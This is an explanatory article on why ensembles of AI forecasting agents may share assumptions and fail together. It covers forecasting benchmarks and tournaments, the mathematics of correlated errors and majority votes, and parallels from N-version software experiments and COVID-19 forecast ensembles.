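# Shared assumptions in ensembles of AI forecasters, and why different models can fail together

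## Forecasting agents, ensembles and the question of independence

A forecasting agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, gathers evidence about a future event and estimates its probability. Traders, companies and researchers use these agents, and they often combine the probabilities from several forecasters, called an ensemble, into one figure. The practice comes from experience with human crowds, where individual mistakes tend to fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel when averaged. Whether this also happens with language models depends on how different their mistakes are. Models from competing companies may have learned from much of the same text, been tuned in similar ways and received the same news articles before answering, which could make their mistakes similar.

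Suppose an analyst asks three models from three companies whether a central bank will cut its main interest rate before the end of the year. They answer 91%, 90% and 88%. If the models used separate evidence and reasoned differently, their agreement is worth more than any one of the answers. But perhaps all three assumed that inflation would keep falling because the same few articles said so. In that case the three answers amount to one opinion, and the analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation she is in. A shared assumption is a premise, stated or not, that several forecasters rely on, so that all of them err if it is false.

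Scott Alexander tried something close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026. He asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Agents from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen gave 7% and 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The closeness of these forecasts is mildly reassuring, but the question will not resolve until 2040. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is slightly more informative because it publishes the reasoning of agents from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch along with expert and community forecasts, so readers can at least check whether the agents give the same reasons.

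### From a question to a probability

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, count a system as a forecasting agent if a language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later score against the outcome. Their scale runs from a single prompt with no search to systems that search the web, call other programs and update their notes many times before producing a number.

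A forecasting agent starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, then searches for evidence. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, supplies most of its own leading bots with summaries from a news service called AskNews. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won its spring 2026 tournament, runs several search services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, according to its maker. In Alexander's test, the FutureSearch agent deployed three subagents (helper copies with narrower tasks) within two minutes. It finished in five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

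The model then reasons from this material to a probability. Metaculus instructs its bots to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It also reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. Metaculus reports using one prompt for all 65 bots it compared in spring 2026. The advice about the status quo is sensible, but when things are about to change fast, it pushes all 65 forecasts in the wrong direction.

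A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a forecast of 86% on one run and 92% on the next. Most agents therefore run the model several times and pool the results, usually by taking the mean or median. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, 86% of the winners who answered its autumn 2025 survey pooled multiple forecasts. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. Many agents then adjust the pooled figure. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) keep theirs between 5% and 95%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake.

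The pipeline is everything around the model: the search, the prompt, the repeated runs and the rule for combining them. An agent's single probability is therefore often the output of an ensemble, produced by running the same model several times.

### Scoring a forecast, and why people pool

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 90%:

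- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The same arithmetic explains the appeal of pooling. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% for an event that does not happen. Their scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. Their mean forecast, 60%, scores 0.36. Someone who cannot tell in advance which forecaster to trust therefore does better on average by using the mean than by picking one at random. If all three say 90%, each scores 0.81, and so does the mean. Pooling improves on a random pick only when the forecasters disagree, and it helps less the more closely their errors move together.

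### The silicon crowd

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and gave it its popular name. They took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, on subjects from the Israel–Hamas war to the Booker Prize. They put each question to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, three times each within 48 hours of its opening, then took the median of all the answers. Nobody yet knew the outcomes, so no model could have memorised them.

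The models' median forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of a human crowd from a 925-participant tournament. The difference was not statistically significant. The models' median also beat the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. In a second study, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. Both models improved, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate still.

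Thirty-one questions are too few to establish that two crowds are equally good. An equivalence test, which the researchers had not planned in advance, could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. That is more than the models' 0.05 lead over the 50% forecaster. The human crowd was also not the strongest available. Philip Tetlock, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that it consisted of educated, reasonably numerate adults, not elite forecasters.

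The paper is less informative about independence than its title suggests. Some of the twelve models were related: GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each appeared in two versions, and Solar was a variant of Llama 2. Three of the twelve beat the group's median, and GPT-4 by itself scored 0.15, but with so few questions, most differences between the models could be due to chance.

The models also shared a lean toward predicting that events would happen. Their average forecast was 57%, while 14 of the 31 events, or 45%, occurred. That gap amounts to about four events, so luck may explain part of it. Schoenegger and colleagues compare the lean to some people's habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, and they argue that taking the median counteracts it. A median cannot remove a lean that most of the models share, though it does discard a few extreme answers, and their calibration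 analysis still found the aggregate overconfident. The paper does not report how closely the models' errors moved together from question to question, so we cannot tell how independent the twelve models were.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The models in that study are now several generations old. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best model still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The comparison used ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a continuously updated test with questions from prediction markets and public databases. By July 2026 the institute had changed its assessment, publishing *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

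Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, so the models' improvement is measured against people who stopped forecasting two years ago. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the questions that come from prediction markets, where the forecaster receives the current market price. A system that repeats this price will look almost as good as the market without adding any information. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

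Live tournaments avoid both problems. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, using a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual bots were still weaker than most of the professionals, nine of whom finished ahead of every bot.

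Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores got worse beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about fifty bots. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the larger teams probably did worse because they included weaker bots. The similar scores for teams of two to ten are consistent with the leading bots making similar mistakes, but the scores are too noisy to prove it.

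On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck counts for a lot. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while the contest was still running, a forecaster who works with Preseen compared such placings to exhibition results.

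Forecasting agents are also used for trading. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, though successes reported in newspapers are a poor guide to how the typical agent performs. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of Mantic use its forecasts in trading decisions and that the company has worked for the British government. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. It remains unsettled how well they do on conditional questions, such as what a policy would change if a government adopted it.

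### Copies, similar models and shared evidence

As these forecasts reach people who act on them, it matters why agents agree. The simplest reason is that they are copies of one model. Averaging ten runs of the same model on the same prompt evens out the random variation between runs but doesn't remove the model's habitual errors. This repetition is easy to miss when the copies have different names. Most forecasting companies build on the same few leading models, and the Hindustan Times notes that the best systems combine models from several firms. Two agents with different brands may therefore run partly on the same model.

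Different models can also resemble one another because their makers trained them in similar ways. Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic used 113 questions from 2025 to study how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models. Their best team included both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Dropping either one and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The two models were therefore close to interchangeable for this purpose, even though rival companies made them. Dropping xAI's Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the order of these losses is more trustworthy than their sizes.

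That experiment cannot isolate the effect of shared evidence. The researchers ran the search once and gave every model the same text, so part of the models' resemblance may come from that text rather than from their training. Even two models with nothing in common would err together if the search returned the same false report to both. The right fix depends on the cause, because running one model more times will not correct its habits, and a bad set of articles will still be bad if an analyst gives it to a different company's model. In the central bank example, all three causes may be at work.

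### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. In the paper's model, monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that kind. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose must take the next name on the same list, with the same errors, whereas its own ranking would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two mild conditions, that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that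 is each firm's best choice regardless of what the other does, yet when both use it, the two hires are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings.

The amount of harm monoculture does is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. Neither result transfers directly to forecasting, since forecasters whose predictions are averaged do not compete for candidates. But in forecasting too, how good a forecaster is alone differs from how much it adds to a group. In a monoculture of forecasters, models with different names share assumptions and so tend to fail on the same questions. Even if the analyst's three models are the most accurate on the market, she could be better off with one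 of them and a somewhat weaker forecaster who doubts that inflation will keep falling.

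## How correlated errors limit the value of averaging

An analyst with three similar models might gain accuracy by replacing one with a weaker forecaster with a different approach. The gain depends on how large each forecaster's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

A forecaster's error on a question is the stated probability minus the outcome. The variance of these errors over many questions, s², measures how widely they scatter around their average. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, ρ, is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no tendency to move in the same or opposite directions, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite ways. For simplicity, suppose that every forecaster's errors average zero and have the same variance, and that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation.

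### The variance of an average

With three forecasters, the error of the average is (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3. Squaring the sum in the brackets produces three squares, such as e₁², and six cross products, such as e₁e₂. Each square is worth s² on average and each cross product ρs², so the variance of the average is (3s² + 6ρs²)/9. With N forecasters there are N squares and N(N − 1) cross products:

variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)ρs²]/N² = s²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

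If the errors of N forecasters each have variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/N. When the errors are uncorrelated, this is s²/N, so the average of ten forecasts has a tenth of the variance of one. When ρ is 1, it is s² however many forecasters there are, because they all make the same mistakes. For values in between, adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first, which does not contain N.

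The same method works when the forecasters are not equally accurate. A less accurate model can be the better one to add to an average if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose the first model has an error variance of s². Averaging it with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its own gives a variance of 0.95s², a reduction of only 5%. Averaging it instead with a model that has an error variance of 1.5s² but a correlation of only 0.2 gives a variance of about 0.75s², a reduction of about 25%.

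### The effective number of forecasters

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent forecasters would have done as well. Setting s²/n equal to the variance of the average and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters:

n = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
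| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten forecasters is as useful as averaging fewer than four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, going from three forecasters to ten adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent forecaster.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits on what a decision-maker can learn from several sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources provide as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on this number "tend to be remarkably low". Additional sources can quickly become almost worthless, even while the decision-maker is still far from certain. Morrison and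 Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising and wrote that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

When all variances and correlations are equal, equal weights are already the best ones, so reweighting the forecasters cannot get past the ceiling. When the variances or correlations differ, other weights can do somewhat better, if someone can estimate them reliably.

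The psychologists Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled how experts who see related evidence come to give similar answers. They note that Robin Hogarth had reached an equivalent formula in 1978. His version uses the correlation between experts' opinions instead of their errors, and measures how well the average opinion tracks the truth. They also describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine received the same five facts and forecast its annual advertising pages. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, which on Hogarth's measure makes the thirteen worth about 1.6 uncorrelated judges. Hogarth advised choosing new experts for their ability to lower the group's average correlation as well as for their individual records.

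The formula also describes a much larger set of real forecasts. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, from 1968 to 2023. They drew random groups of up to twenty economists, averaged each group's forecasts and compared the average's squared error with that of a typical individual. At the shortest horizon, averaging five economists reduced the squared error by 16% for economic growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen reduced it by 19% and 39%. Averaging helped less for growth because the economists' errors were more strongly correlated for growth (an estimated 0.80 to 0.84 across horizons) than for inflation (0.58 to 0.65).

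The formula assumes that every pair of economists has the same correlation, and formal tests on the survey reject that assumption. The formula nevertheless fits almost perfectly. Diebold and colleagues explain why by proving that it gives exactly the mean squared error averaged over all possible groups of a given size, if s² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by s². They also show that adding the eleventh forecaster brings 1.8% of the improvement that adding the second brought, whatever the correlation. A low correlation makes all the gains larger, but they still come mostly from the first few forecasters.

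### Shared bias and independent scatter

So far we have assumed that each forecaster's errors average zero. Forecasters who share a false assumption may instead all err in the same direction. To see how averaging works in that case, we need to separate misjudgement from chance. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability of 70%, and a forecaster says 82%. Her misjudgement is 12 percentage points, and the rest of her error is outcome noise, which comes from chance in the event itself. On questions like this one, outcome noise adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to everyone's expected Brier score, and averaging cannot remove it.

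Now suppose that each forecaster's misjudgement has two parts, a bias b that they all share and an independent scatter with standard deviation s, where s no longer includes outcome noise. Averaging divides the variance of the scatter by N and leaves the bias alone:

expected squared misjudgement = b² + s²/N

If forecasters share a bias of 0.12 and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.0144 + 0.0225, or about 0.037. Averaging ten forecasters reduces this to about 0.017, but averaging even a million would not reduce it below 0.0144. Halving the shared bias would reduce the expected squared error of the ten-forecaster average to about 0.006.

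A bias of 0.12 is plausible. Schoenegger and colleagues' silicon crowd had a bias of about that size, though chance may explain part of it.

The usual correlation coefficient can also miss shared bias, because it subtracts each forecaster's average error before comparing them. Suppose each forecaster's error combines a shared bias of b = 12 points with an independent error whose standard deviation is s = 15 points. If the bias is upward on about half the questions and downward on the rest, the forecasters' errors will have a correlation of b²/(b² + s²), or 0.39, which implies a ceiling of about 2.6 effective forecasters. If the bias is upward on every question, the correlation will be zero, and an analyst would conclude that the forecasters were perfectly independent even though they all shared the same bias.

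Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero, so their theorem does not cover a constant bias. However, their method for estimating ρ multiplies the raw errors together without subtracting the averages. Applied to these misjudgements, it would give 0.39 in both cases. An analyst who reports a correlation should therefore also report the average error.

### When disagreement helps

In a 1994 paper on neural networks, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed exactly how much pooling gains from disagreement. For any one question,

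squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. To derive it, write each member's error as the error of the mean forecast plus that member's distance from the mean. Squaring gives a cross term, but the distances from a mean always add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel over the whole group.

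It is tempting to conclude that an ensemble should be as diverse as possible. Consider an event that happens, and two teams of three forecasters:

- Forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.097 and a spread of 0.007, so the pooled error is 0.09.
- Forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have an average squared error of 0.117 and a spread of 0.027, so the pooled error is again 0.09.

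The wider team has four times the spread but is no more accurate, because its members' average error is higher by the same amount as the added spread. Asking a model to exaggerate its doubts in one run and its confidence in another could produce this kind of diversity.

Averaging helps more when forecasters make their larger errors on different questions. Suppose two events both happen, and two forecasters each give one event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so each has a mean squared error of 0.13. If both give 0.9 to the same event, averaging their forecasts leaves the error at 0.13. If they give 0.9 to different events, the averaged forecast is 0.7 for both events and the error falls to 0.09, even though neither forecaster is more accurate than in the first case.

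Aitchison and colleagues use this decomposition to explain why Grok 4 was so hard to replace in their five-forecast team. The models they tested individually scored within a few points of one another, so differences in diversity mattered more than differences in accuracy. The explanation would be less convincing for a pool of one excellent model and four poor ones. The researchers also note that later work extends the decomposition to other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score they used.

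### Majority votes

Some systems ask each model for a yes or no and go with the majority. The classic argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right, provided the number of jurors is odd to avoid ties, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of eleven 92%.

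When votes are not independent, the jury's accuracy depends on why they are related. Suppose each member is still right 70% of the time, but one question in five contains a trap, such as a widely believed false premise. Each member is right on 80% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the trap questions, and votes independently within each kind. A large jury will get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the trap questions wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%.

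A second jury faces questions that vary in difficulty but include no traps. Its members are right 55% of the time on the hard questions, which are 64% of the total, and about 97% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy of 70% and the 0.19 correlation between their mistakes are the same as in the jury with traps. But because they are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, the jury's accuracy approaches 100% as members are added, though slowly.

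| Jury | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Traps on one question in five | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Uneven difficulty, no traps | 73% | 77% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.19, the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 5.25. Five independent jurors would be right 84% of the time. The jury without traps eventually passes that figure, but the jury with traps never reaches it. The effective number measures the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. To predict how a large jury will do, we need to know how often most of its members are wrong about the same question.

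The jury with traps becomes slightly less accurate as it grows from 11 members to 101. In a small jury facing a trap, enough members may happen to vote correctly to produce the right verdict, but in a large jury this is very unlikely. A large majority is therefore poor protection against a false premise that most members accept.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a similar effect in language models. They gave agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, play money to bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the agents' mistakes was about 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 1.38 independent ones. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The agents were also unanimous, whether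 right or wrong, far more often than independent agents would have been.

The experiment used small models and questions whose answers were already known, so we can't infer from it how correlated today's forecasting agents are. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the correlation. A betting market also gives more influence to agents with more money, so its accuracy may not follow the formula for a simple average. Still, the experiment's result is hard to reconcile with treating forty copies of a model as a useful crowd.

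### What one correlation leaves out

An average error correlation can hide groups of near-duplicate models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports an average error correlation of about 0.60 among selected models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82.

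Clusters matter because an analyst can choose which forecasters to average, while the formula based on average correlation describes groups picked at random. Suppose ten equally accurate forecasters form two clusters of five, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 within each cluster and 0.1 between clusters. All ten together are equivalent to 1.96 independent forecasters. Two picked at random are equivalent to about 1.37, but one from each cluster are equivalent to 1.82, nearly as many as the full set. An analyst who knew which models belonged together could therefore save the cost of running the other eight.

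The best choice of forecasters also depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers several types of forecaster, with errors more closely correlated within a type than between types. It concludes that the most accurate type should form the majority in a small group, while the type whose members are least alike should dominate a large one. This follows from the variance formula, because the members' individual variances contribute less as the group grows, until almost all the remaining error comes from what the members have in common.

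A correlation between pairs says even less about rare failures of the whole group. Imagine ten forecasters who each fail badly on 5% of questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between their failures. This could happen in at least two ways:

- About once in 96 questions, a premise that all ten rely on turns out to be false and they all fail. Otherwise each fails independently 4% of the time.
- About 21% of questions are hard. Each forecaster fails independently on 24% of the hard questions and never on the others.

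All ten forecasters fail together about once in 96 questions with the common premise, but only about once in 7.5 million with the hard questions. The variance formula gives the same result for both cases because it depends only on how often each forecaster fails and how strongly each pair's failures are correlated.

A track record may not reveal the danger either. There is a 35% chance that the common premise will hold on all of the first 100 questions. If it does, the ten forecasters will each have failed about 4% of the time, apparently independently. The analyst would then have good statistical grounds for trusting their agreement, until the premise failed and all ten were wrong on the same question.

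Such failures have little effect on the Brier score. The worst possible score on a single question is 1, so if all ten forecasters say 99% and are wrong on one question out of 96, that error adds only about 0.01 to their average score. But a trader who staked most of her capital on that question because all ten agreed could lose nearly everything. Spreading her money over several questions might not protect her, since forecasts about interest rates, house prices and bond yields could all depend on the assumption that inflation will keep falling.

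## Independently built models that failed together in other fields

Software engineers, epidemiologists and climate scientists combine models built by different people, and researchers in each field have checked whether the models' errors are independent. The cleanest test comes from software, where experimenters could keep the builders apart and compare every output with a known correct answer.

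### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the two outputs differed.

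Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

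The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), at these rates two or more versions should have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many and roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

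Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than this average suggests. One version from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together less than once, but the Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia version failed. A shared teacher is an unlikely explanation, because all the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

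About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Both shortcuts look sensible, so students could have taken them without copying each other.

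Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting together, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the voting failure rate would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who used voting and assumed independent failures would therefore have made the system safer but badly overestimated how safe it was.

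### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual programming by a class of students. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. As evidence, they cited a UCLA study of six versions in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

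In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because voting fails when a majority of versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. The UCLA study had published no failure rates, so readers could not tell whether the failures were independent. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which Knight and Leveson thought left the programmers little room to differ.

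Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 versions developed with a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

The critics had a stronger case when they questioned whether the result would generalize. The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and they all worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. They also pointed out that nobody had run a controlled experiment to show that better development methods reduce joint failures. The experiment is good evidence that writing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently, but the factor of ten is specific to these programs and inputs.

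The role of the specification is also unsettled. All 27 students worked from the same document, so an ambiguity could have misled many at once. Knight and Leveson had corrected the document after an earlier experiment and thought that none of the common faults came from it. Shape of Code says that people often suspect the shared specification, but that there is no known published study isolating its effect. Forecasting agents similarly share the wording of a question and its rules for deciding the answer.

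### Uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail together. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. A difficult input is one with a high θ.

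Suppose we draw two programmers at random. On a given input, each one's program fails with probability θ, and since the draws are independent, both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. Independence would give only E[θ]². The joint failure rate exceeds this by the variance of θ, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

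For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. A version then fails on 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 2.5%, about seven times as many. The correlation between the two versions' failures is 0.39, although the programmers had no contact and no common training.

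| | If failures were independent | With uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| Most of three versions fail | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Most of a very large group fail | near 0% | 5.0% |

Voting loses nearly all its benefit in this example, because on the hard inputs a majority is as likely to be wrong as a single version, however many versions vote. As in the jury example, adding versions helps on inputs where θ is below 0.5 and hurts where θ is above 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee constructed one case in which seven versions did better than any smaller or larger group.

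Versions that are individually reliable can still fail together. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, on about 99% of inputs all versions are correct, no more than 10% of versions fail on any input, and the average failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Voting among five versions reduces that rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions for illustration, without measurements of θ, so the examples show the effect uneven difficulty can have, but not how uneven it is in practice.

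In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument to versions that come from two different development methods, A and B. The probability that both fail is then E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and the covariance can be negative. Suppose method B has the same difficulty pattern as in the example above, but a different 10% of inputs are hard. Each version still fails on an average of 5.9% of inputs, but both fail on only about 0.11%, less than a third of the rate under independence. An ensemble therefore needs a second method with different hard inputs, since a second author who works in the same way may add little.

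### COVID-19 forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Dudley and Eisenberg found that the errors of selected models of case numbers had an average correlation of 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82. With four clusters, it rose to 0.91, and many pairs were above 0.95.

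These figures depend on which models are compared. Dudley and Eisenberg kept only models that had at least a year of forecasts in common with another model, and different pairs overlapped in different periods. As a result, two models can appear very similar but have opposite correlations with a third. A looser selection of up to 58 models gave similar results. Even with 20 clusters, the first cluster contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

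Events that no model could have predicted also contribute to the correlations. If a new variant sends cases up, every forecast from the week before will be too low, even one based on perfect use of the evidence. Part of the 0.60 therefore comes from such events, and an unknown part comes from choices the modellers shared.

Dudley and Eisenberg give three reasons why the groups' models converged. Most groups relied on the same surveillance data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few added sources such as wastewater or people's movements. Most also used one of a few types of model, such as compartmental models, which divide the population into categories like susceptible, infected and recovered, or statistical models that extend recent trends. Groups also tuned their models for individual accuracy, and organisers often weighted models by the same measure, so groups had little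 reason to submit a different but slightly less accurate model. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. One possible test would be to compare groups that used different data. As a remedy, the paper proposes rewarding each model for what it adds to the ensemble.

To illustrate how correlation limits the benefit of averaging, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 models whose average error is only 5% smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the latest observation. They calculate that if the errors were independent and unbiased, the ensemble's error would be 0.95/28, or about 3% of the baseline's. This is too low, because averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by 28 but its typical size by only the square root of 28, about 5.3. The ensemble's error would be about 18% of the baseline's, an improvement of 82% instead of 97%.

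Their broader point still holds after the correction. The real ensemble's error was 66% of the baseline's, compared with 87% for the median model and 67% for the best one. Putting the median model's 87% and a correlation of 0.60 into the variance formula gives a predicted 68% for an ensemble of 28 models. The close match is partly luck, since the accuracy figures are for forecasts of deaths and the correlations are for forecasts of cases.

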